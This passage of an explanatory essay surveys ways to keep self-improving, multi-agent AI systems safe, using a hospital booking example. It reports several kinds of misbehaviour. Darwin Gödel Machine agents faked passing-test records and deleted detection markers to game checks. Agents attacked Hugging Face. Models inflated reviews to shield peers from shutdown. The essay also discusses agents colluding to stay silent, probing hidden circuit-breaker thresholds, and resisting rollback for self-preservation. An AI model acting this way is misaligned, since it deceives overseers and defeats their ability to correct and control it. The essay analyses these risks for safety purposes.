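| Remedy | Form | What it brings in from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Fixed rules | What people knew when they wrote the rules |
| Verifier | Human review of a sample | Fresh judgements |
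| Comparison and rollback | Reset to a saved version | What the saved version had learned from people |
| Diversity | More random output | Nothing |
| Diversity | Outside data | Fresh information, if it bears on the behaviour at issue |
| Forgetting | Weakening weights or deleting the oldest memories | Nothing |
| Forgetting | Removing unsafe memories | Whatever the safety measure contains |

More random output can make matters worse. Engineers control randomness with a setting called temperature. In a choice between two actions, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to one, so agents that ask in 80% of cases would then ask in 67%. More randomness has some use when good behaviour has become rare. Agents that ask in 5% of cases would ask in 19%, so the habit would be less likely to vanish from the data they learn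 from, which might slow the loss. But Wang and colleagues argue that a step that uses only the system's present state cannot add information about human values. If they are right, more randomness cannot restore what the agents have lost.

Rollback can restore a lesson the agents have lost, because the saved version still contains what people taught it, but it can't supply anything newer. If the hospital's agents return in May to their January state, they will again ask before deleting, but they will know nothing about the risks of merging patient records, a task they first learned in April.

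Deleting the oldest memories is a risky form of forgetting because, in a library that people started and agents extended, the oldest entries are the most likely to have come from people. They may include the rule about deletions. Outside data can also lack information about what people want. A fresh copy of the clinic timetable, for example, contains nothing about when staff want an agent to ask. Of the remedies in the table, human review is the most direct way to bring in new information about what people want, but it is also the slowest and most expensive, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

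### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system that rewrites its own code and tests each new version. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier *Goedel Machines*, which describes a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is good. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests.

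The system begins with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours versions with high scores and few offspring, but any version can be picked. The parent studies records of its own test results, proposes an improvement, and writes it into its code to make a new version. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the most promising versions go on to 200. Any version that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, whatever its score.

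After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same, and the gains came from changes to the code around it, which added better editing tools and a way to make several attempts and choose among them. The models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on them.

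The archive's entry requirement is much looser than Lonkar's gate, and this seems to have helped. Twice in the best version's ancestry, a new version scored below its parent but later led to something better. A gate that rejected every decline would have removed both of these versions. This suggests that strict gates slow progress, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The scores came from small sets of tasks, so some of the dips may be noise. Zhang and colleagues also compared the archive with a system that always built on its latest working version, not one with a strict gate. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, goes further by measuring how productive a version's whole line of descendants is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The hospital could use a loose standard for procedures that agents may explore on a copy of the database and a strict one for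 procedures that touch real bookings.

For safety, Zhang and colleagues ran every version in a sandbox, an isolated environment with strict time limits and restricted network access. They also recorded each version's parent and the exact changes made to its code. They found no malicious behaviour, but some agents cheated by producing false records showing that their code had passed tests that never ran, and later treated those records as true. Sakana AI, which took part in the work, also describes the cheating in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

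The researchers then tried to make the system fix this problem. They scored each version on whether it really used its tools, and detected false claims through special markers in the records. One version earned a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers, against explicit instructions, so the detector no longer found anything. Another version actually reduced the problem but scored 1.67 out of 2, so a gate based on the score alone would have selected the version that removed the markers.

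The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, which made such cheating less frequent but did not stop it. They caught this case because they could see what had changed in the agents' record of descent. People had written the programming tasks, so the tests brought in outside information every round, but only about programming. No person had to approve a change before the system built on it.

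The case is a good argument for putting the gate and everything it relies on beyond the agents' reach. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) proposes similar protections for robots, under which certain safety measurements may never get worse, some components cannot be modified, and people can always pause learning or roll it back. Zhang and colleagues also kept the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive fixed, though they did so to save computing power and suggest making them editable later. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a newer system called Hyperagents can already edit the procedure by which it modifies itself.

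### Safety training alongside self-improvement

A gate acts after a change, but developers who train a model's weights can apply correction at every step. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, tested this on three small models with one to four billion weights. They first let the models improve themselves for 500 steps without safety measures. The share of harmful requests that the models refused fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps, so a check after step 500 would have come late.

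Their remedy begins by finding the internal features that cause a model to refuse, which make up less than 2% of the features they examined. Training then maximises

$$\text{task performance}-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original features}\,\|\,\text{current features}),$$

where the divergence covers only the safety features and $\lambda$ sets how heavily a departure counts. The other features can change freely. Liu and colleagues report that this preserved safety with little loss of ability, and did so considerably better than adding a reward for safe answers.

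The anchor worked better than the safety reward, even though the reward evaluates every new answer and the anchor only preserves what the original model had. This complicates the case for outside information, because a good baseline may be enough to maintain an existing habit. However, the anchor does not help with risks that the original model never learned to recognise, and it requires access to the model's internal workings. It also would not protect the hospital's library, which lies outside the weights and still depends on the gate and the saved versions.

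### What correction costs

Rollback discards useful learning along with the harmful part. Suppose the hospital's monthly test shows that the agents have stopped asking, and 6,000 changes have been admitted since the last good result. Returning to that state would discard all 6,000, though perhaps only one caused the problem. With good records, the engineers can find that change by restoring the version from halfway through the month, testing it, and repeating the process on whichever half contains the drop. This takes about 13 tests. It works less well if the decline was gradual, or if the change did harm only in combination with an earlier one. Weekly tests would leave fewer changes to discard but require more testing.

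Removing the harmful procedure may not remove its effects, because an agent could already have copied it into its own notes or built a tool from it. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful attempt is enough to prove that an attack works, but proving recovery requires checking every place where the harmful content could become active again. In their review of 683 papers, they found little evidence on repairing such copies and tools, or on what happens once a repaired system resumes learning. The second gap is worrying for the hospital. If its agents dropped the habit of asking because the hospital rewarded speed, agents restored to January's state will face the same reward and may well drop it again. Rollback also restores only the system, as Lonkar stresses, so it does not undo any harm already done outside it.

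A fixed gate causes a different problem when the correct behaviour changes. Suppose a tenth of the deletions in the hospital's tests involve dummy bookings that engineers created to test the software, and the managers decide to let agents delete these without asking. Agents that follow the new rule will ask in about 89% of the tests. That is 0.08 nats from the baseline, so the system would reverse a change that the managers wanted. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) notes that rejecting an update after a rule change may preserve an obsolete rule, while accepting it may damage abilities that are still needed. The paper recommends separate tests for the behaviour that should stay the same and the behaviour that should change. The hospital would then require agents to ask in 99% of the tests on patients' bookings and apply the new rule only to the dummy bookings.

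Someone also has to decide when to change the reference. Lonkar's method is a "bridge test", which a new reference passes only if it is not much worse than the old one on any protected ability. Small losses can still add up. If each replacement is allowed to lose one percentage point, ten replacements could lower the rate of asking from 99% to 89%, so the hospital should replace its reference rarely and keep the first one for comparison. Statistics can't determine which abilities to protect or how large a loss to tolerate. Lonkar leaves these choices to whoever is responsible for the system, but it would be unwise to give them to a team that the hospital judges on speed.

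Sheth and colleagues want developers to update the safety target continually as a system gains abilities and its surroundings change. Existing methods can adjust a reward when human feedback shifts, but most assume a limited task, and Sheth and colleagues regard extending them to open-ended systems as an unsolved problem. They also warn that people's preferences may adapt to what the machines produce. This is a serious difficulty for the view, because the outside reference is useful only while it remains independent of the collective. Hospital staff who have approved thousands of deletions may start to approve them without reading. If the engineers then treat those approvals as fresh evidence of what people want, the agents will learn that asking is a formality. The engineers could guard against this by comparing the approvals with the number of patients who arrive to find their appointment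 deleted.

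## The view that agents should be governed by shared rules and by one another

A hospital can test and roll back its own agents, but not agents that belong to someone else. If it opens its booking software to agents that work for local doctors' surgeries and an insurer, it can't read those agents' notes or retrain them, and their owners may replace the underlying model without telling anyone. People who hold the third view would therefore seek much of the safety through rules for the environment that agents share, covering who may enter, what each agent may do there and the penalties for a breach. Bariach and Law (2026) take this position in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, arguing that building well-behaved models one at a time is not enough because safety will depend on the world in which agents collaborate.

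This approach suits a collective that keeps changing, because a rule built into the environment, such as the signature requirement on deletions, binds new and altered agents alike without anyone having to inspect their weights. The hospital still has to know who it is dealing with, and it needs a way to respond to harmful acts that no permission covers.

### A market with entry rules

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) present the fullest technical design in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They worry that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any task that people routinely do, could first appear as a network of narrower agents that pass work to one another, and that no single developer could test it. They propose that such agents trade services in a market connected to the open internet only through channels that people define and monitor. The earlier *Virtual Agent Economies*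 (2025) classifies such markets by whether they arise deliberately or spontaneously and by how freely they connect with the ordinary economy.

In the hospital's case, the insurer's agent would first get a cryptographic identity that nobody can forge, and the market's directory would list the insurer as its legal owner. Any agent that the insurer's agent creates would also be linked to the insurer. The agent would then have to pass tests, such as whether it resists manipulation by other agents and whether an overseer can reliably stop it. Next it would register a role. A "booking requester" might see free slots and ask for one, but the database would block its access to medical notes.

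For riskier tasks, the agent deposits a bond. Its actions go into a log in which each entry contains a code computed from the one before, so anyone checking the log can detect changes to old entries. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the injured party or to an insurance pool. The market can also cancel the agent's identity and shut it out.

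Agents with a good record would get wider access, but reputation works poorly for agents that change. If the insurer's agent behaves well for a year and then gets new weights, its record describes a system that no longer exists. Tomašev and colleagues would recertify agents periodically as tests improve. The hospital could go further and cut an agent's access whenever its model changes, with a fine for owners who conceal the change. An agent's link to its legal owner survives updates, so it is a sturdier basis for enforcement than a record of good conduct.

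Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more, although they admit that risks are often hard to estimate in advance. They would also charge agents for spoiling shared resources. An agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant makes searching worse for everyone, so it would pay a high fee. The hospital could charge a similar fee for additions to its library of procedures, but this would do little to keep out dangerous ones, because a harmful procedure that is original might incur only a low fee.

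The design is a blueprint, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that many of its parts still need developing. They also want every agent to be aligned individually, so that safety doesn't depend on the environment alone. They hope that several imperfect defences will be robust together if they fail for different reasons.

### When obeying pays

A penalty deters an agent only if the agent is likely enough to be caught. If a breach saves the agent $g$, the penalty is $F$ and the chance of detection is $q$, the breach gains $g-qF$ on average. Obeying pays when

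$$q > \frac{g}{F}.$$

Suppose the insurer's agent gains 2 points, on its owner's scoring scale, by cancelling an appointment without asking the patient. If the penalty is 10 points, the agent does better by obeying the rule only when the chance of detection exceeds 0.2. If the hospital detects only one breach in ten, the agent gains an average of 1 point each time it breaks the rule. The hospital could raise the penalty above 20 points rather than improve detection, but then each mistaken conviction would hurt an honest agent more than twice as much, and owners of honest agents might stay away.

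Other agents could raise the chance of detection considerably, because they see messages that no person reads. But an agent that acts only to maximize its score won't report a breach if it loses 1 point by checking the facts and filing the report, and gains nothing in return. The hospital will then detect only the breaches it can find by itself, and the rule may fail even if every owner would prefer all agents to keep it. Enforcement therefore requires rewarding agents for reporting breaches or giving them a duty to do so.

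With a reward, the sum has to cover the reports that fail. If the overseer confirms 80% of true reports, the reward must exceed $1/0.8 = 1.25$ points. It must not make false accusations profitable, so the hospital might pay 3 points for a confirmed report and charge 2 for a rejected one. An agent that expects confirmation with probability $p$ then gains by reporting if

$$3p-2(1-p)-1>0,$$

which means $p>0.6$. Agents would keep vague suspicions to themselves and report breaches for which they had decent evidence.

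A duty to report works by penalizing silence. If the hospital later discovers one silent witness in ten, the penalty must exceed 10 points. Engineers can easily raise the chance of discovery by staging breaches. For example, they could have a test agent cancel a dummy booking where the other agents can see it, then check which of them report it.

Human groups have faced the same problem, often with no authority to pay the people who enforced the rules. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson, 2003) models groups in which some members cooperate, some defect, and some cooperate and also punish defectors at a loss to themselves. Cooperating lowers a member's payoff by the same amount however the others behave, but the loss from punishing grows with the share of defectors. If each act of punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by $k$ and a share $z$ of the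 group defects, a punisher loses $kz$ per encounter compared with someone who only cooperates. With $k=1$, that loss is 0.5 when half the group defects and 0.01 when one member in a hundred does.

Punishers are therefore at little disadvantage once almost everyone cooperates. Even weak competition between groups, in which more cooperative groups tend to replace less cooperative ones, can then sustain punishment. In the simulations, cooperation survived in much larger groups with punishment than without it.

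For the hospital, this suggests that reporting is harder to establish than to maintain. The hospital may have to reward reports generously at first, while breaches are common, and can reward them less later. The comparison has limits, because Boyd and colleagues' result depends on competition that favours cooperative groups. An operator who copies whichever collective works fastest could easily favour groups that spend no time on reports. And when breaches are rare, agents that would never report one do as well as the rest, so the habit of reporting could disappear unnoticed. Staged breaches would help with this too.

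### Whistleblowing and civic reminders

*How to control an agent swarm* (Krishnan, 2026) proposes whistleblowing and civic reminders. Krishnan wrote it in August, after the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which he attributes to three causes: the agents ran without their usual guardrails, they are gullible enough to be misled by one another, and they seek rewards in ways that nobody approved. The incentive calculation addresses only the reward-seeking. A gullible agent may cancel an appointment because another agent has persuaded it that the patient already agreed.

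A reminder could make agents less gullible. In the hospital, for example, the software might answer every request to cancel with a note that another agent's word never replaces a patient's consent, and that agents must report any other agent that suggests otherwise. The reminder should appear when an agent acts, so that it doesn't get lost as the OpenClaw user's instruction did.

Krishnan relays some support for this from OpenAI, which found that adding ChatGPT's normal program and standing instructions made the agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. But the comparison changed the program along with the instructions, and it did not test whistleblowing or civic reminders, so the effects of those two measures remain uncertain. Krishnan also cautions that guardrails can stop an attack without revealing whether the agents were still inclined to carry it out.

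### How enforcement could fail

Agents may agree not to report one another. Suppose two agents work together every day, and each can save 2 points a day by skipping the patient's consent. An agent that reports its partner earns 3 points once, but the partner will probably stop keeping quiet in return. By the second day, keeping quiet has earned more than reporting. The hospital can make such agreements harder by changing which agents work together and by hiding a reporter's identity from its colleagues. Tomašev and colleagues would also search the market's records for suspicious patterns, such as circular payments. But they point out that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages, and agents might learn to keep quiet in the same way.

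A severe penalty can also discourage reports, so raising $F$ may lower $q$. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes research suggesting that a model acting as manager may inflate its review of another model if a bad review could get that model shut down. If the penalty doubles to 20 but witnesses' reluctance cuts the chance of detection from 0.25 to 0.08, the expected penalty drops from 2.5 points to 1.6, and the agent again gains more from the breach than it expects to lose.

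Training agents to cooperate may also make them less willing to report a teammate, though this is an open question. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and encourages them to reach objectives together. In the Hugging Face incident, according to War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, some agents refused to join what one called "clearly infrastructure hacking", but none is known to have alerted a person.

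Adding witnesses helps only if they react differently. Ten witnesses that each independently have a 5% chance of reporting give a 40% chance of at least one report, twice what the hospital needs. But Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misalignment may be correlated across instances. If the ten are copies of one model and all react alike, the chance stays at 5%. The hospital would do better with witnesses built on several models, together with ordinary software that checks for missing consent.

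Rules also lag behind what agents can do, as when the rule about deletion did not cover merging patient records. As a partial answer, Tomašev and colleagues propose a circuit breaker, an automatic safeguard that responds to general signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in transactions or in the number of new tools. It may begin by slowing a few agents or charging them more. In the extreme case, it pauses all non-essential activity until someone has worked out what happened.

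Agents that know what level triggers the brake can stay just below it, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep the triggers hidden and vary them. Varying them is essential when agents share notes, because the agents can record whether the brake acted at each level they tried. If a fixed trigger lies at one of 1,000 possible levels, they can find it in about ten attempts by halving the range each time. They would probably set off several alarms in the process, which gives the hospital a chance to notice. A procedure that wrongly cancels two appointments a week is harder to catch because it never causes a sudden rise in anything.

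The most basic doubt is whether penalties matter to a model at all. People dislike losing money, but a language model has no obvious reason to. A penalty can still have an effect if developers use it in training, if the operator removes agents that incur it, or if an agent reads about it and takes it into account. Only the last is deterrence in the usual sense. Powell, in *The Linguistic Foundations of "Agents on the Loose"*, criticises treating language-model agents as strategic actors and designing incentives for them. In his account, such agents rework traces of existing language and have no autonomous intentions. Someone who rejects his theory of language could still share the practical worry, because the calculation above assumes that agents weigh penalties when deciding how to act.

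Even an agent that weighs the consequences may have little to lose. War on the Rocks quotes one of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which reasoned that its utility "may be already near zero" and that sacrifice was therefore rational. If the hospital can take at most 1 point from an agent, the agent still gains from a breach worth 2 points, even when detection is certain.

The best reply is to penalise the owners. An insurer has money and a reputation to lose, and it can weigh the consequences of a penalty. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to corporate law, under which a firm can be liable for harm even if no one identifies the employee responsible. Liability works more slowly than deterring the agent itself, because the insurer may change its agent only after patients have missed treatment. It also becomes complicated when agents with different owners cause harm together. Franklin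 and Rachman (2026) point out in *Q&A* that existing laws and norms deal with individuals or organisations, and a swarm of agents is not clearly either.

### Who may amend the rules

As agents gain abilities, someone has to keep changing the rules, and whoever can do so may also be able to remove the protections. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that powerful people or the agents themselves could capture the central systems their market needs, such as the directory of identities. They want several independent bodies with authority to investigate and intervene, but do not set out how the rules would be amended.

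Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer different institutions to hold different powers, as they do in markets. He also asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, likewise favour many legitimate centres of oversight, and want users and communities to decide which goals a system pursues.

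There is little basis yet for giving agents a vote. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, note that existing research offers little insight into whether leaders and elections improve the decisions of groups of LLM agents. Agents can create their own institutions. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, describes how the agents in the Hugging Face incident invented commands such as VETO and, when impersonators appeared, identity badges. But those institutions helped the agents coordinate an attack, so the rules agents make for themselves will not necessarily protect anyone outside the group.

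The hospital could let agents propose amendments and point out loopholes, which they may well find before people do. A committee of clinicians, patients and representatives of the surgeries would make the decisions, and the engineers would carry them out but would have no vote. In an emergency, the engineers could tighten a rule at once, but the change would lapse after two weeks unless the committee confirmed it. Any loosening would have to pass the update gate first. A patient who lost an appointment could appeal to someone who works for neither the hospital nor the agent's owner. The hospital would have to accept that some obsolete rules would stay in force longer than necessary, because the same procedure would make its protections hard to remove.

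## The view that agents should learn to care

Rules and penalties deal only with behaviour that somebody has described in advance and can detect. Suppose a patient answers a hospital reminder with "Fine, whatever, it hardly matters now." An agent that marks the appointment as confirmed has broken no rule, but a good receptionist would worry and tell a nurse. People who hold the fourth view want agents to care what happens to the patient and therefore act like the receptionist. But they use "care" in more than one sense, and an agent could care in one sense without caring in another.

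### Two senses of care

*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) distinguishes caregiving from "caring as such". Caregiving is concern for another's welfare. A good caregiver helps people become able to run their own lives, and sometimes goes against what they want now in favor of what they would want on reflection. Caring as such is the capacity for anything to matter to someone. It is morally neutral, because members of a drug cartel care about their work just as staff of Médecins Sans Frontières do.

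The difference matters for safety. If one of the hospital's agents cared deeply about a tidy schedule, it would care in the neutral sense, and it might delete untidy bookings more stubbornly than an indifferent agent would. Another agent might reliably protect patients even though nothing matters to it. The hospital needs its agents to protect patients, and it can at least partly test whether they do. It is much harder to find out whether anything matters to an agent, and learning that something does would not show that patients are safe.

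According to Rousse, ethical care must also respect accountability, autonomy, reciprocity and non-domination. If a patient asks to cancel a cancer screening, an agent that cancels at once is only catering to the request. An agent that secretly keeps the booking out of concern for the patient's welfare overrides the patient's choice. A better agent would mention what the screening is for, offer another date, and cancel if the patient still wants to.

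Rousse worries mostly that AI may weaken people's own capacity to care. That capacity takes practice in skills such as noticing that something matters, putting a vague unease into words, and making and keeping promises. If the hospital's agents handled every request and apology between departments, the staff would get less of this practice. They might then become worse at noticing when the agents go wrong, which the second view relies on them to do. Rousse's argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, but the concern is plausible, and it suggests that a caring agent should sometimes leave work to people.

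### Softmax's case against control

Softmax is a research lab run by Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI. Its April 2025 mission essay, *Align to flourish*, describes "organic alignment", in which individuals who depend on one another come to share the goal of making the whole group flourish. For example, liver cells and muscle cells do different work but share the goal of keeping the animal healthy. Softmax wants AI agents to learn to join groups in this way, eventually including groups with people.

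Most AI companies instead train a model to obey someone or to follow written principles. Softmax classes both as control and calls control a "deceptive trap", because it works best while the AI is weak and people need control least. Whoever writes the rules will sometimes be wrong, and a more capable agent is more likely to have better judgement than they do. In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Shear argues that a model aligned to its user's wishes will help a terrorist who wants to make nerve gas. A model that follows written rules will meet situations where the rules no longer make sense.

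This is a good reason not to rely on rules alone, but it doesn't show that rules become harmful as agents improve. If the hospital's agents had excellent judgement, requiring a signature for deletions would take some time but do little other harm. If the agents followed their own judgement instead, that judgement could be wrong, and the hospital can rewrite a bad rule far more easily than it can change what an agent has learned to value.

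Shear thinks enforcement is still needed even when agents care. In his view, police forces and immune systems both catch the exceptions when "the real system", which is care, fails. Most people would not rob their neighbours even if no police existed. The disagreement with the third view is therefore partly about whether care or enforcement contributes more to safety.

In October 2026 Softmax published two more essays by David Bloomin and Shear. According to *Writing*, Softmax's list of its publications, "Origins of Trust" contrasts two theories of where trust in AI systems comes from, and "The Field of AI Alignment" reviews the main approaches, including their assumptions and weakest points.

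### Why agents would have to keep realigning

An agent that learns its role from others has to keep learning, because the others are learning too. Suppose one of the hospital's agents sends reminders a day ahead, and another starts moving patients into slots that fall free the same morning. The first agent's timing worked before this change, but now some patients get a reminder for an appointment that has already moved. If the first agent starts sending reminders on the morning itself, a third agent that relied on the old timing may also have to adjust.

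Agarwal (2026), in *Red Button, Blue Button*, an essay for Softmax, illustrates the problem with an online poll in which everyone chooses a button. If more than half press blue, everybody survives. Otherwise only those who pressed red survive. Pressing red is always safe for the person who does it, so a simple calculation favours red. But if 45 people in a group of 100 press blue, all 45 die, whereas nobody dies if 60 press it. Someone who wants to keep everyone alive usually does best to go with the majority, which requires knowing what the others are like.

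Agarwal reports that, in an informal comparison, chatbots that answered quickly tended to choose blue, and those that reasoned at length chose red more often. This might mean that training on mathematics and code teaches models to treat other people's choices as fixed. Agarwal concedes that small changes in wording can alter the answers, so the comparison is very weak evidence.

People's values change as well. A century ago, many parents thought it obvious that raising children properly meant beating them, and Agarwal expects some of today's obvious values to look as bad later. An AI system should therefore stay open to correction by a changing network of people and institutions instead of being tied to the preferences of 2026. This resembles the second group's wish for fresh outside information. But Agarwal would include successor AI agents in the network, and if they come to outnumber people,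 the values the system tracks may no longer be mainly human.

### What Softmax has built so far

According to the mission essay, Softmax runs simulations of simple game-like worlds in which many agents learn simultaneously by reinforcement. The first goal is for agents in small groups to learn to align with one another. If that works, each group will act as a single larger agent and learn to align with other groups. The lab will repeat this process until the agents are capable enough to join groups with people. Agarwal calls the intended training "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution". It would reward agents for reasoning well about other agents and for finding forms of cooperation that last even when agents could gain by cheating.

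By 2026 the lab also offered online game leagues, or "coworlds", in which people and their coding agents compete and cooperate. Softmax expects skills such as negotiation to carry over from these games to the real world. But a ranked league rewards whatever behavior wins, so its effect on how much agents care depends on how each game awards points.

The lab has also sponsored research on causal emergence, which tries to measure how much of a thing's behaviour each level of organisation explains. For example, a nurse's decision to stay late might depend partly on her tiredness, partly on her family and partly on her ward. If researchers could measure this for an AI agent, they could check whether it behaves as part of a group that includes people. In the interview with Complex Systems, Shear said the method still needed too much computation.

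Softmax's publication list contains essays but no experimental papers. For now, Softmax supports its view with biological analogy and general argument, so the hospital would have no measured results to base a decision on.

### From self-maintenance to helping others

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed argument that agents could come to care. They start from two facts about living things. A living thing is part of the world it acts on, so the world can damage its senses, its limbs and its ability to decide. It can also die, which they describe as entering a terminal state, in which its actions have no effect and no outside reset can bring it back.

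Living things drift towards such states unless they work against it, by eating or repairing themselves for example. An agent under the same conditions would have to maintain itself to last. But it can't foresee every threat, so it does best to keep many options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues express this as maximising empowerment, the influence that an agent's actions have over its future. The standard formula for an agent in state $s$ that looks $n$ steps ahead is

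$$E_n(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'),\qquad I(A;S')=\sum_{a,s'}p(a)\,p(s'\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{p(s')}.$$

Here $A$ is the agent's next $n$ actions, $S'$ is the resulting state, and $p(a)$ is the probability that the agent chooses the actions $a$. The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much the actions reveal about that state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

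If each course of action always leads to the same result, empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of different results the agent can bring about. A booking agent that can place a patient in any of four slots has 2 bits of empowerment. If the software ignores the agent and assigns a slot at random, the agent has 0 bits, even though four results are still possible. An agent also has 0 bits in a terminal state such as death, so an agent that maximises empowerment will try to avoid dying even if nobody rewards it for surviving.

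An agent can increase its own empowerment by helping others. Suppose a second agent can supply any of four interpreters on request. The booking agent can now bring about 16 combinations of slot and interpreter, which is 4 bits of empowerment. If the second agent breaks down, the booking agent's empowerment falls back to 2 bits, so it has a reason to repair the second agent. But if it looks only an hour ahead, it may not think the repair is worth the effort.

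Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent under these conditions never fully controls even its own body. The boundary between itself and the world then depends on what it can predict and coordinate with, so it may come to count a reliable partner as part of itself. They think this could lead an agent from protecting itself to caring about others.

The weak step in the argument is from valuing partners because they are useful to valuing them for their own sake. If the second agent stops taking requests and picks interpreters by its own judgement, in a way the booking agent can't predict, the booking agent has 2 bits, the same as if the second agent had broken down. The booking agent therefore scores higher under the formula when the second agent is obedient, and gets no credit for the second agent's independence, which a caregiver is supposed to support. The formula also gives the booking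 agent no reason to help a patient who will never come back.

Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that restricting others often backfires in the long run because it reduces what the group can achieve together. That may well be true where agents depend heavily on one another, but this incentive gives less protection to people the agents can manage without.

The paper offers a framework and reports no experiments of its own, but it draws on other researchers' simulations. In one, an agent sought the widest variety of future actions and states. When the researchers made it also seek variety in a second agent's states, it gave up some of its own freedom so that the second agent, its "pet", could move about more.

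Another simulation had two agents that each needed to keep their bodies in balance to survive. Agents that could merely see a partner's condition did not help. They helped only when the partner's discomfort counted as part of their own. With invented numbers, suppose an agent's discomfort is 2 and its hungry partner's is 6, and sharing food would change these to 3 and 2. An agent that counts only its own discomfort loses by sharing. If it adds a share $w$ of its partner's discomfort to its own, it gains by sharing when

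$$3+2w<2+6w,$$

which means $w>0.25$. Both simulations support the idea that concern for another can guide an agent's behaviour. They do less to show that shared vulnerability produces that concern, because in each case the researchers chose whose condition the agent would take into account.

The conditions that are supposed to produce care also create a danger. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but they suggest that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents might accept correction because they share people's priorities. The hospital would face this problem whenever it rolled an agent back. If the agent regards the restored version as itself, it loses little by failing and is hardly mortal in the sense the argument requires. But if it regards being replaced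 by January's version as its own end, it has a reason to prevent the rollback.

### Training models to negotiate

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *Learning to Negotiate*, training a language model towards "collective agency", an ideal that some of them had proposed earlier. Its four parts are knowledge, benevolence, power (the ability to carry out one's intentions) and vitality (the ability to adapt and keep growing). Benevolence means supporting other people's agency and well-being, which is close to caregiving. An agent is supposed to keep extending all four in itself and in others, with no fixed end point.

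The researchers used another model to write 1,100 dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator, and prepared 25 pairs of opposed roles, such as one agent focused on cutting costs and another on achieving the highest quality. In each exchange, the model in training took one role and a frozen copy took the other, and the two had up to seven rounds to agree on a plan. A separate model decided whether they had agreed and scored a written summary of the plan from 0 to 5 for collective agency. Failure to agree scored 0.

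The model went through each dilemma eight times. Training made the behaviour in an exchange more or less likely according to

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the score of exchange $i$ (the actual formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator). The researchers applied this to the words of the negotiation and not to those of the summary, so that the model would learn to negotiate better instead of writing better summaries.

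They compared the resulting model with the original, Qwen3-14B, and with a version trained towards collective agency on open-ended questions without any negotiation. A newer model, GPT-5.2, judged pairs of answers to 100 conflict tasks and 100 open-ended questions. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped inconsistent verdicts. For answers sampled with some randomness, the table gives the share of comparisons won by the model named first.

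| Comparison | Conflict resolution | Collective agency, conflict tasks | Collective agency, open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without negotiation vs original | 41.8% | 58.0% | 68.7% |
| Trained by negotiation vs original | 63.0% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| Trained by negotiation vs trained without | 72.8% | 51.4% | 40.4% |

Training without negotiation made the model's answers fit the ideal better but made it worse at resolving conflicts. Anantaprayoon and colleagues found that its proposals often matched the values but were impractical. Training by negotiation improved both, and the average number of rounds needed to agree fell from 2.07 to 1.64. When the models always output their most likely words, the gain over the original was smaller and noisier, at 57.1% for conflict resolution and 51.8% for collective agency on open-ended questions. Scores on general tests of instruction-following,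 science and mathematics stayed about the same.

These results are respectable for a small model trained on one graphics processor for about 110 hours, but their cause is less clear. The two trained versions differed both in their questions and in whether they negotiated, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not test these differences separately. They also warn that quicker agreement may reflect premature compromise. No person judged the answers.

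Scoring failed negotiations as zero is particularly worrying because it could penalize an agent for rightly holding out against a bad plan. If seven exchanges score 4 and one ends without agreement, the seven each get an advantage of about 0.4 and the failure gets about −2.6. In the hospital, an agent should keep refusing to cancel an appointment without the patient's consent, however long its colleague argues, but this kind of training could weaken that refusal.

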